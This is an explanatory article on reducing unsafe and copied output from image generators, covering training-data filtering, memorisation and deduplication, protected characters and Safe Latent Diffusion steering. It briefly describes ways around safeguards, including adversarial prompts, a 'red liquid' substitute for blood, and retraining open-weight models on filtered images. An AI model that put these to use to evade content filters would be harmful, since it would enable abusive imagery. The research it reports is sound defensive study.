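The company wanted to remove sexual and graphically violent pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images. Its staff defined each category, gathered a few hundred examples and counterexamples, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. To reduce false alarms, they then set the classifier to flag nearly everything that might be unacceptable and had people label the flagged images, most of which were harmless. To find what it missed, they trained hundreds of versions on different portions of the labelled images and noted which unacceptable pictures these versions tended to miss.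 They then searched the unlabelled collection for similar pictures and had people label those too.

For the final run, OpenAI favoured recall (the share of unacceptable images that the filter catches) over precision (the share of caught images that are unacceptable). The company reasoned that it could teach a model more later with extra data, but that making a model forget is much harder. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the discarded images didn't break OpenAI's policy.

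OpenAI then trained two copies of GLIDE, the predecessor of DALL·E 2, with identical settings, one on the full dataset and the other on the filtered dataset. The model trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit or graphic content when asked for it, though the post gives no figures. It also produced almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", while the model trained on the full dataset produced mostly men but some women.

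This happened because filtering had removed 14% of the captions containing "woman" but only 6% of those containing "man". OpenAI suggests the gap arose because web images may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and because the classifier itself may have been biased.

To correct the imbalance, OpenAI gave each remaining image a weight. It trained a second classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets to guess which of the two an image came from, and set

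weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

OpenAI illustrates the idea with cats and dogs. Suppose a dataset holds 100 photographs of each, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, leaving 50 cats and 25 dogs. Dogs made up half of the original dataset but only a third of the filtered one, so a dog photograph comes from the unfiltered dataset with probability 0.6 and from the filtered one with probability 0.4. This gives a dog a weight of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and the same calculation gives a cat a weight of 0.75. During training, the software multiplies the model's error on each image by the image's weight, so the 25 dogs count as 37.5 images in total, as do the 50 cats.

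OpenAI deliberately kept the second classifier weak, because a strong one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of detecting broad groups that had become rarer. After reweighting, the changes in the two words' frequency shrank to 1% and −1%. (The post swaps the two words here, so it is unclear which became slightly more frequent.) Word counts are only a rough measure of what a model draws, but OpenAI also reports that its reweighted model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples that had revealed the problem. However, reweighting can't restore variety. If the filter has removed most pictures of women at the beach, reweighting only makes the few that remain count for more.

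OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent training images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This gave the model more training data and made it less likely to underrepresent women, but it also meant relying more on other safeguards. An early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce sexual content, so OpenAI added blocklists, refusals and output filters.

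### Stricter filtering, from Stable Diffusion 2.0 to a controlled test

Stability AI trained the first Stable Diffusion models on web data that included explicit images, then used a stricter filter to remove such images for version 2.0. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), people who made explicit pictures found the new model of little use. The paper also compares search results for explicit content on CivitAI, a site where users share models and images, across the 1.x, 2.x and later SDXL generations. It reports a strong association between filtering and less explicit use, but lists changes in design and users' preferences as other possible causes.

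Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, avoided most of these complications by training one model design repeatedly and changing only its data. Their largest datasets held about 8 million images. The classifier LlavaGuard had marked 1.2% of the original images as unsafe, in categories including nudity, violence, self-harm and hate. The researchers made one version of the dataset without these images and others with extra copies of them. They gave every model the same 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them adversarial (meant to draw out unsafe pictures) and 1,000 harmless.

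| Unsafe share of the training data | Unsafe share of the generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Three other classifiers flagged different numbers of images as unsafe than LlavaGuard did, but the model trained on no unsafe images was the safest according to all three. The effect appeared only with adversarial prompts. With harmless prompts, every model produced unsafe images about 1% of the time, so an ordinary user would not notice whether the developer had filtered the data.

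The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of 1 million instead of 8 million, the unsafe share of the output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Training on the smaller dataset also repeats each image about eight times as often, which might have explained the rise. But when the researchers trained another model, with 0.6% unsafe data, for twice as long, its unsafe rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. Removing the same fraction of a larger dataset should therefore bring a similar benefit, although web collections are hundreds of times larger than the datasets in this test.

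Filtering worked best against sexual content and nudity, while the rates for hate and self-harm were not significantly related to the amount of unsafe data. This fits what happened with Stable Diffusion 2.0. Filtering can remove the examples a model needs to learn what a naked body looks like, but a humiliating scene can consist entirely of ordinary things. Friedrich and colleagues also tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the overall unsafe rate rose by about 6 percentage points a year while nudity stayed flat. Like Zhang and colleagues, they suspect that developers concentrate on nudity, but add that more capable and realistic models would score worse even with unchanged filters.

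The filtered models' images scored as well as the other models' images on standard measures of quality and match to the prompt. Those measures don't include how many of the chief executives pictured are women, so they can't rule out the side effect that OpenAI found.

### How many images it takes to learn a face or a style

Filtering for nudity leaves celebrities and painters in the data. To exclude them, a developer would need to know how many pictures of a person a model can be trained on before it can reproduce their likeness. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, call this number the imitation threshold. Training many models from scratch on different numbers of pictures would measure it directly but is far too expensive, so they compared people and artists who already appeared in the training data at different frequencies.

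The researchers drew up four lists of 400 names each: celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. They searched the training captions for each name, then used a recognition model to check whether the image showed that person or style. On average, only 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a name did. The researchers then generated 1,000 images per name and scored how closely these resembled the training images. They sorted the names by frequency in the training data and used a statistical test to find the first point at which the scores jumped.

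| Model | Training dataset | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical styles | Modern styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | LAION-400M | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | LAION-2B-en | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION-2B-en | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION-5B | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

Two checks support these estimates. Fifteen people rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their judgements of who was recognisable matched the threshold 82.5% of the time. Verma and colleagues then trained an existing model further on people and styles it had never seen, and it needed about 250 images to imitate them.

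Removing famous people from the training data looks very difficult. Johnny Depp appears in about 89,600 images in LAION-2B-en. A filter that found 99% of them would leave nearly 900, more than twice the threshold for celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.1, so the developer would have to find more than 99.5%. Searching for names won't achieve that, because captions vary. Verma and colleagues were puzzled that Stable Diffusion could draw the actress Thandiwe Newton, whose name appeared with only 172 pictures, until they found another 12,177 under "Thandie Newton".

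For someone with 500 pictures in the data, removing half might be enough to keep the model from drawing a recognizable likeness. Most private people already have far fewer pictures in the data than the model needs to learn their likeness, so removing them would respect their privacy but hardly change what the model can draw. It also would not stop a user from producing a likeness by uploading a photograph of the person or training the model further on a few photographs.

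The threshold is a group average, so it may not hold for an individual. Some people with more pictures than the threshold were still hard to imitate, such as Cacee Cobb, who is alone in only 6 of her 706. The figures also come from older models with published training data, and newer designs may need fewer examples. A model may still copy a particular photograph of someone who is below the threshold. That risk depends more on how often the photograph is repeated in the training data, and developers reduce it by removing duplicates.

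### Licences, opt-outs and cloaking

A developer can start with images it has permission to use instead of deciding which images to remove. OpenAI did this in part for DALL·E 3, whose training data came from publicly available and licensed sources. Training only on licensed or openly licensed pictures would address many objections from photographers and artists. But a photographer's licence doesn't include the consent of the people in the picture, and it may not cover a cartoon character on a child's T-shirt.

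Generated images can also pass on whatever earlier generators learned from web photographs, even when the new training set contains no such photographs. Friedrich and colleagues, for example, trained their main models entirely on pictures made by the generators FLUX and Midjourney. Warhol's portraits of Prince raise the same problem, because he based them on a photograph.

Developers who keep using web images can try to leave out those whose owners object, but signs of objection are hard to detect automatically. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examines two such signs, the first of which is a watermark. The researchers inspected 1,308 random images from LAION-5B and found watermarks on 176, or about 13%. The watermark score that LAION publishes with its data caught 51% of these, and only 34% of the images it flagged had a watermark. In this sample, someone relying on the score would have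 missed 86 watermarked images and removed about 174 images without watermarks.

The second sign is a website's terms of service. The researchers looked at the 50 websites that supplied the most images to part of CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B. About a third of those images came from sites whose terms restrict use to personal, research or non-commercial purposes. A developer could exclude these sites entirely, which would be simpler than judging each picture, but a site's owner often doesn't own the pictures on it.

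Individual opt-outs put the work on the person who objects. LAION's researchers argued that their search tool lets people find their own pictures and ask for removal. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) counters that the same tool helps others collect personal information, and that pictures spread beyond anyone's control once they are online. If an artist withdraws her own website from a dataset, copies of her work posted by fans and galleries stay in it. By Verma and colleagues' estimates, a few hundred of these copies with her name in the caption would be enough for a model to learn her style. A removal request that arrives after a model has been trained affects only later models.

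Cloaking is meant to work without the developer's cooperation. The best-known example is Glaze, which Shan and colleagues presented in 2023. An earlier version of *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes Glaze as adding noise too faint for people to notice, so that a diffusion model cannot imitate an artist's style. Similar tools exist for photographs of faces.

Glaze can protect only the copies to which an artist applies it, not unprotected copies already in datasets. It makes small changes to pixels, which resizing, compression or deliberate cleaning may weaken. Changes that mislead one model's image encoder may not mislead a later model's. Someone who wants to imitate the style can also save a protected picture and wait for a better cleaning method, and the artist can't improve the protection on that saved copy.

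### What remains after filtering

In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on no known unsafe images still produced unsafe pictures for 18.3% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 22.8% for the model trained on the unfiltered data. To test whether the cause was unsafe training images that LlavaGuard had missed, the researchers rebuilt the dataset, keeping only images that all four of their classifiers rated safe. This discarded another 14.7% of the images but lowered the overall unsafe rate only from 16.6% to 13.6%. Training on 1.5 million real web images that LlavaGuard classified as safe raised the rate to 23.1%, so the use of generated training images did not explain the unsafe pictures either.

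Changing the text encoder to SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe content, helped more, lowering the rate to 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the generator combines harmless parts into unsafe pictures. They inferred this by ruling out other explanations, without tracing how any particular picture came about, but everyday examples make it plausible. OpenAI's testers could ask DALL·E 3 for "red liquid" instead of blood, and a filter that removed every picture of red liquid would also remove harmless pictures, such as those of tomato soup.

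The same ability to combine concepts limits what removing abuse images from LAION-5B can achieve. The Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, says these images may have added little to what a model can already do by combining "the concepts of sexual activity and children". It still gives a strong reason to remove them, which is that repeated copies teach a model to reproduce particular victims. To prevent the combination, a developer would have to leave one of the two concepts out of the training data. Few would want a generator that can't draw children, so the practical choice is to exclude adult sexual images too. Likewise, a model that has learned both nude bodies and an actor's face can generate a nude image of the actor without having trained on one.

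Later training can also undo part of the benefit, even by accident. Friedrich and colleagues trained their models further on a small set of attractive pictures that the four classifiers had all judged safe. The unsafe rate of the cleanest model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, perhaps because the extra training made all its pictures more realistic. That model was still safer than those that had started with unsafe data, but by a smaller margin.

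Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do this on purpose, by training it on the missing images.

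## How often generators copy their training images

Generators sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly, which researchers call memorisation. Filters for nudity or violence don't prevent this, because the copied image may be a harmless portrait or product photograph. Published estimates of how often it happens vary widely, partly because researchers define a copy differently and partly because many chose prompts that make copying more likely.

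### What counts as a copy

A generated image almost never matches a training image pixel for pixel, so researchers measure how close the two are and choose a cut-off. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used the distance

√(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are matching pixel values in the two images, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values. (Other papers usually cite this study as Carlini and colleagues.) Saving a picture as a JPEG at half quality changes it by about 0.02 on this scale. The researchers counted a distance of 0.15 or less as a copy.

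Pixel distance can mislead because plain pictures are close to one another whatever they show. In a test on tiny images, a generated blue sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image but was not a copy, while a real copy was 0.07 from its original. The sky was about as close to many other training images, whereas nearly all the other training images were more than 0.2 from the copy. For these small images, Nasr and colleagues therefore checked whether the nearest training image was unusually close compared with the next nearest ones.

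Most later studies use SSCD, a neural network trained to recognise copies even after someone has altered them. It turns each image into a vector and scores two images by the similarity of their vectors, with 1 for identical images. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) compared ten possible detectors, and SSCD did best on artificial test images that reused part of another picture. The paper counts an image as a copy if it contains an object, in the foreground or background, that also appears in a training image with at most minor changes, so an image of a new person in front of a copied background is a copy.

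Studies use different cut-offs, so an image that scores 0.6 can count as a copy in one study and not in another. Somepalli and colleagues looked for copies among images that scored above 0.5, while *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) requires more than 0.7. According to *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025), researchers also use 0.7 to separate near-complete copies from images that keep only a template, such as the same layout with a different object.

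The reported rate of copying also depends on whether researchers count images or prompts. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* generates 20 images for each prompt and counts the prompt as memorised if any of them passes the cut-off. If each image had an independent 5% chance of passing, the prompt would have a 64% chance of being counted as memorised (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Some papers report a similarity score that can be mistaken for a rate of copying. *FPAN* (2025) uses the 95th percentile of the similarity scores, so a result of 0.6 means that 5% of the generated images scored above 0.6. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) tested SSCD on pairs of images with a known overlap and found that the scores were scattered when a quarter or half of the picture was the same, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of a picture is copied.

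### Early searches for copies

The two best-known measurements date from 2022 and 2023. Somepalli and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 captions drawn at random from part of its training data. Nasr and colleagues gave the same model and Google's Imagen the captions of the images repeated most often in the training data. A third study, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023), used prompts written by real users.

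| Model | Prompts | Images generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 9,000 random training captions | 9,000 | About 170 images scored above 0.5 (1.9%) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Captions of the 350,000 most repeated images | 175 million | 109 training images copied |
| Imagen | Captions of the 1,000 most repeated images | 500,000 | 23 training images copied |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 100,000 prompts from real users | 100,000 | About 1,200 images scored above 0.5 (1.2%) |

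The first result is the source of the often-quoted claim that 0.5% to 2% of Stable Diffusion's images partly duplicate training images. The rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower, because the result has two main biases that work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Training captions can contain phrases that the model associates with a particular image, which makes copying more likely than with a typical prompt. But the researchers compared the generated images with only 12 million training images, less than 0.6% of the training data, so they will have missed copies of any other training images.

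The 109 images are even less suitable for calculating a rate of copying. Nasr and colleagues chose the most repeated training images because these are far more likely to be memorised. They also counted each training image once, however many times the model reproduced it, and considered it only if at least 10 of the 500 pictures generated for its caption were nearly identical to one another. Their distance rule identified 94 copies, and inspection by eye brought the total to 109, or about one for every 3,200 captions. This proves that the model can copy, but dividing 109 by the 175 million pictures generated would not give the chance that a user receives a copy.

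Imagen's rate of 23 copies from 1,000 captions is about 70 times Stable Diffusion's, but the comparison is unfair because the longer list for Stable Diffusion included many images that were repeated less often. In a more informative test, the researchers looked for training images unlike most others. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual, each of which appeared only once in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's larger network and its longer training on a smaller dataset.

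Of the images copied from Stable Diffusion's training data, 58% were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject. The model can also produce a person's likeness without copying a training image. It generated a recognisable picture of Barack Obama whose distance from every training image was above 0.3, so the picture didn't count as memorised.

The search with real users' prompts comes closest to ordinary use, but the 1.2% of images it flagged were only suspected copies. Some of the matches were false alarms, often because both pictures had a simple texture. The researchers also missed some copies because they searched only about 40% of the training data, and the model they tested was from 2022.

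### OpenAI's deduplication experiment

OpenAI found copying in the predecessors of DALL·E 2 and tried to eliminate it by removing near-duplicate images from the training data. Its staff first took 50,000 prompts from the training data, generated an image for each and sorted the results by similarity to the training image paired with the prompt. They checked the closest matches by hand and found a few hundred copies, less than 1% of the images generated.

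Nearly all of the copied images were simple vector graphics, and all had near-duplicates in the training data. In OpenAI's example, the same clock appeared in separate images showing one, two and three o'clock. Deleting only exact duplicates would not have removed any of these images.

Comparing every image in the dataset with every other would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so OpenAI sorted the images into clusters of similar pictures and looked for near-duplicates only within each cluster. With 1,024 clusters of equal size, this needs about a thousandth of the comparisons. In a test on a small part of the data, the method found 85% of the duplicate pairs and missed those whose images were in different clusters.

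To find more duplicate pairs, OpenAI repeated the clustering on different random parts of the data. This moved the cluster boundaries, so a pair separated in one clustering could fall together in another. In a test, OpenAI found 97% of the duplicate pairs by searching every cluster that an image belonged to across five clusterings. If the clusterings had missed pairs independently, five would have found more than 99.9%, so some pairs must be hard to catch wherever the boundaries fall.

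OpenAI then kept one image from each group of near-duplicates, which removed almost a quarter of the dataset. The staff worried that this would remove useful variety, since clocks showing different times might help a model learn to draw the time. They trained one model on the full dataset and another, with identical settings, on the deduplicated one. Human raters slightly preferred the second model's images.

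When OpenAI repeated the search with the same 50,000 prompts, the model trained on deduplicated data produced no copies. OpenAI also compared each generated image with the entire training set, in case the model had copied an image with a different caption, and again found none. By a standard statistical rule, finding no copies in 50,000 attempts is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 50,000. That would still be a large improvement on the few hundred copies found earlier, and the result is more convincing because the prompts were captions from the training data.

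Deduplication doesn't always work this well. Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10, a research collection of 50,000 tiny images, but the number of training images copied in about a million attempts fell only from 1,280 to 986. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was also trained on partly deduplicated data. In the 2023 study, Somepalli and colleagues found that it hardly ever copied any of about 50 heavily repeated images, some of which version 1.4 had copied. But it still produced the suspected copies in the search with users' prompts.

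### Why models memorise

Repetition is one cause. In the 2022 study, Somepalli and colleagues found that a random image in their part of LAION appeared about 12 times, while the images that Stable Diffusion closely matched appeared 34 times on average. But repetition can't be the only cause, because small models trained on 300 photographs of faces, probably all different, often copied them. Copying became infrequent with 3,000 photographs and undetectable with 30,000.

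Captions also affect copying. For the 2023 study, Somepalli and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on 10,000 LAION images and measured the 95th percentile of similarity between generated and training images. It was 0.64 when no image was repeated, 0.66 when some images were repeated with the same caption, and 0.58 when they were repeated with different captions. A specific caption seems to help the model retrieve one image, and using several captions for that image weakens the connection. The most effective remedy in the study was to write 20 extra captions for each image and pick one at random each time the image was used in training. When no image was repeated, this lowered the score from 0.64 to 0.42. Visually simple images were also more likely to be copied, which fits OpenAI's experience with vector graphics.

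The remaining cause of copying is long training on too little data. In theory, a network that minimised its training error perfectly would only ever produce its training images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that training normally stops long before that point.

They trained small diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale faces of 32 by 32 pixels and checked the output as training went on. An image counted as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. With their standard network, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, however many faces there were. Copying began much later, after a number of steps that grew in proportion to the number of images, n:

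steps before copying begins ≈ 300 × n

With 1,000 training faces, the model would start to copy after about 300,000 steps, and with 10,000 faces after about 3 million. A developer can avoid copies by stopping training after the pictures become good but before copying begins, and this safe period grows with the dataset. With about 330 faces or fewer, there is no safe period because copying begins before the pictures are good.

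Copying began later with larger datasets even when Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole dataset in every training step. Every model had then seen each of its images equally often after the same number of steps, so the delay can't be explained by models seeing each image less often when there are more of them. They argue that a network first learns smooth patterns, which are nearly the same for any large sample of faces. To reproduce individual images, it has to learn a much more jagged function, which takes longer the more images there are. Wider networks reached both stages sooner, which may partly explain why Imagen copied more than Stable Diffusion.

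The number 300 applies only to this experiment. The largest network had 16 million weights, compared with 890 million in Stable Diffusion, and the faces had no captions. But the general pattern also appears in a large model. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes training Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on captioned images. After about 8,000 steps, the generated images were as varied as the training data. After about 262,000 steps, their similarity to the nearest training images had doubled and some were copies.

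The theory also suggests why repeated images are at risk of being memorised in a dataset of billions. Some images are repeated far more often than others, so a model may have trained long enough to memorise those few while it is still far from memorising the rest. Somepalli and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that repeating every image 1,000 times would change nothing if the number of training steps stayed the same.

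### Preventing copies during generation

Developers can also look for signs of copying while an image forms, without searching the training data. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) measures the size of the prompt's effect on the predicted noise, the difference that guidance multiplies by s. A memorised prompt has an unusually large effect because it steers every starting noise towards the same picture. The method needs only a few generation steps and also identifies the words that contribute most.

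Changing the prompt slightly is a simple way to reduce copying. In the 2023 study, Somepalli and colleagues added or replaced words in the prompt at random, which lowered the similarity score for images repeated with the same caption from 0.66 to 0.56. Training with varied captions lowered it to 0.47, but random prompt changes can be used on an existing model.

Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, trace part of the problem to how Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads short prompts. The model always receives 77 text vectors, and the software fills any empty places by repeating the marker that ends the text. CLIP's training makes the vector for this marker summarise the whole caption, so a prompt of 30 tokens also sends the network more than 40 near-copies of its summary. When Kim and No blanked out the vectors for the prompt's words, the model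 still produced almost the same memorised picture. Filling the empty places with exclamation marks and hiding the end marker suppressed the copying without retraining.

Kim and No find support for their explanation in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which fills the empty places differently and makes far fewer exact copies. However, its developer had also deduplicated the training data, so the comparison doesn't show which change reduced the copying. The tests on version 1.4 are better evidence because they changed only the text vectors.

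Other methods work on the attention layers. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) suppresses a small number of attention heads, the units that work in parallel within such a layer. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) adds that, for any such method to count as successful, the images must still match their prompts reasonably well. Otherwise, a method that turned every memorised picture into noise would get a perfect score.

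Nearly all of these tests use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 2, even in papers from late 2026, because researchers have a list of 500 prompts that version 1.4 is thought to have memorised. But the list is unreliable. After removing duplicates and captions that didn't match their images, *From Modes to Memories* (2026) kept only 70 prompts that reproduce a whole training image and 24 that reproduce part of one.

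No comparable list exists for newer models, nor any good estimate of how often they copy. *You Don't Need All That Attention* reports that near-complete copies are much rarer in newer models with deduplicated training data. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) argues that some must remain even in Stable Diffusion 3, since unusual images and long training can also cause memorisation, but it gives no rate. Kim and No say nobody has yet examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX systematically.

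### Characters that appear without being named

A generator can reproduce a protected character without copying any one image. Such a picture may have a low similarity score, but a character in a new pose can still infringe copyright, as *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) notes. Removing duplicates from the training data does little to prevent this, because the model can learn what a character looks like from many different pictures.

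He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, tested this with 50 popular characters. GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, judged whether each picture showed the intended character and was right 82.5% of the time. The generator Playground v2.5 produced about 60% of the characters when the prompt named them and about 48% when it described them in up to 60 words without naming them. Even a request for a video game plumber tended to produce Nintendo's Mario. A user can therefore receive a protected character without asking for it, and a filter that looks for names won't detect it.

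The researchers then tested two remedies. One had a language model rewrite the prompt as a more generic description, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 3, and the other used a negative prompt. The table shows how many of the 50 characters GPT-4V still detected, averaged over three runs.

| Negative prompt | Character's name as prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
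| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten associated words | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Neither rewriting the prompt nor adding a negative prompt was enough alone. Rewriting often failed because the new description kept words closely associated with the character. The negative prompt had little effect while the main prompt still contained the character's name, probably because the two prompts produced noise predictions that were too similar, as with jailbreak prompts. It had more effect once the main prompt was more generic.

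The combination also worked on three other image generators, reducing the number of detected characters from 25–34 to 2–5. The pictures still matched the general request, such as a cartoon mouse, about as well as before. However, so few characters remained that the detector's mistakes could account for a good part of that number. The test also assumed that the software had already identified which character to put in the negative prompt, which is easy if the user types the name but harder if the user only describes the character, for example as a plumber.

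More recent tests show that the problem persists in commercial products. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 generators in March 2026, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4 and Nano Banana. The 1,809 prompts covered 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. For most of the generators, an automatic detector recognised one of these subjects in the output from between 30% and 45% of the prompts.

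These percentages don't apply to ordinary use either, because every prompt named or described a character, celebrity or logo. They are probably too high even for such prompts. In a separate test, the detector classified only 68% of images correctly, and the published scores imply that about four in ten of its detections were false alarms. It also counted anything recognisable, whether or not the prompt had described it.

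Two Amazon models and one from Runway refused about 80% of the prompts that contained a name, and most of the named prompts they accepted were for logos. When prompts described the subject without naming it, the 14 generators refused only 7% to 8% on average, and 27% to 28% of the prompts produced a recognisable result. Celebrities appeared least often, although the generators seldom refused prompts about them. A written description rarely identifies one person's face, though it can specify a superhero's costume fairly completely.

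## Steering the model while it generates

Steering changes the generation steps but not the model's weights. The simplest kind is the negative prompt, which He and colleagues tried against cartoon characters. A negative prompt acts on the whole picture whether or not anything unwanted is forming, so the result often looks quite different from the image the user would otherwise have got. Adding "dressed" to the prompt also tends to change too much, according to CVPR Daily, a conference newsletter. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) made the correction more selective.

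### A second direction

At each step of Safe Latent Diffusion, the network makes one noise prediction without any text, one for the user's prompt and one for a fixed safety text. The standard safety text lists 20 terms, including "hate", "nudity", "blood" and "weapons". The software combines the three predictions as

guided noise = unconditional + s × (conditional − unconditional − γ)

Without γ, this is ordinary guidance. The new term is

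γ = μ × (unsafe − unconditional)

where "unsafe" is the prediction for the safety text. The difference in brackets is the direction in which the safety text would push the picture, so subtracting γ pushes the other way. The software sets the factor μ separately for every number in the latent:

μ = min(1, S × |conditional − unsafe|) where conditional − unsafe < λ, and μ = 0 elsewhere

The threshold λ decides which numbers to correct. When it is small, these are roughly the numbers for which the safety text's prediction is higher than the prompt's, and Schramowski and colleagues treat them as the ones leading towards unwanted content. The scale S decides how quickly the correction reaches full strength. (The paper prints "max" instead of "min" but describes a cap, and the code in MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion* limits the factor to 1.)

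In the earlier negative-prompt example, Safe Latent Diffusion would change only the second number of ordinary guidance's result, whereas the negative prompt changed both. The predictions were (0.2, 0.1) without text, (0.4, 0.2) for the prompt and (0.3, 0.5) for the unwanted content, with s = 5. Take λ = 0.01 and S = 1,000. The prompt's first number is 0.1 above the unwanted content's, so μ is 0 there. Its second number is 0.3 below, so μ reaches 1 and γ = (0, 0.4). The guided noise is then (0.2, 0.1) + 5 × (0.2, −0.3) = (1.2, −1.4), compared with (1.2, 0.6) from ordinary guidance and (0.8, −1.0) from the negative prompt.

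Two further settings, warm-up and momentum, control the timing. During the warm-up, which lasts several steps, the software calculates γ but doesn't apply it, because the early steps settle the composition and a strong correction could replace the whole picture. Momentum strengthens corrections that keep pointing the same way by adding a share of their running average to each new one. If the correction of 0.4 recurred at every step, a share of 0.3 would raise it towards 0.4 / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.57. The average builds up during the warm-up, which helps when unwanted content already fills much of the picture by the time steering begins.

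### Testing on prompts that look harmless

To test the method, Schramowski and colleagues built I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), a set of 4,703 prompts that people had typed into Stable Diffusion. They searched Lexica, an online gallery of generated images, for 26 terms such as "bullying" and "drug use", and collected the prompts behind up to 250 images per term. Because the search matched terms to the images rather than to the wording of the prompts, many of the prompts look harmless, and an automatic toxic-language scorer marked only 1.5% as toxic.

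Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated ten images for each prompt. Two classifiers then checked the images, Q16 for offensive content in general and NudeNet for exposed genitals. An image counted as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Threshold λ | Momentum share | Inappropriate images, all prompts | Inappropriate images, sexual category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
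| No steering | – | – | – | 39% | 35% |
| Negative prompt | – | – | – | 18% | 12% |
| Weak | 15 | 0 | 0 | 29% | 23% |
| Medium | 10 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% | 14% |
| Strong | 7 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% | 9% |
| Maximum | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 9% | 6% |

The 39% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts whose images matched unpleasant search terms. The 9% is also uncertain, because Q16 flags some unobjectionable pictures. Schramowski and colleagues put the classifiers' false-alarm rate at about the share of images flagged at the maximum setting, so most of the images still flagged at that setting may be harmless.

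A plain negative prompt removed about as much offensive content as Safe Latent Diffusion did at its medium setting, but Safe Latent Diffusion kept the picture closer to the original. The researchers show this advantage with examples but don't measure it. For nudity, the medium setting tended to add something like a bikini, and the stronger settings a dress.

Harmless-looking prompts matter because a filter that searches for forbidden words will let them through, and because the user may not want the result. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, the documentation for a public version of the method, includes a prompt for "the four horsewomen of the apocalypse" in the style of several artists. One is Tom of Finland, known for homoerotic drawings, so the prompt can suggest nudity without using any sexual words.

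Prompts that don't suggest nudity can still produce it. Schramowski and colleagues typed the names of 50 countries followed by "body" and generated 100 images for each. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, but for "Japanese body" the figure was over 75%, which the researchers trace to similar associations in the LAION training data. Steering at the strong setting lowered the average to about 9% and the Japanese figure to 12%. Prompts that produced more nudity before steering still tended to produce more afterwards.

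Steering also reduced inappropriate images on I2P more than filtering the training data did. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developer had filtered out explicit ones, still produced inappropriate images 40% of the time overall and 29% in the sexual category. Maximum steering lowered the rate in the sexual category to 5%. The two versions also have different text encoders, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

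Steering appears to reduce image quality moderately. On ordinary captions, the FID score, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), rose from 14.4 without steering to 18.8 at the maximum setting. But in a separate study, people judged the steered image at least as good as the original in 62% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the setting.

### DALL·E 3's second attempt

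An early version of OpenAI's DALL·E 3 sometimes turned innocent requests, such as one for a person enjoying a picnic in a park, into suggestive pictures, especially of women. In the launch version, a classifier examined each finished image, and the system used steering only if the classifier detected a racy one. The system then sent the prompt back to the generator with an instruction to steer away from whatever had triggered the classifier.

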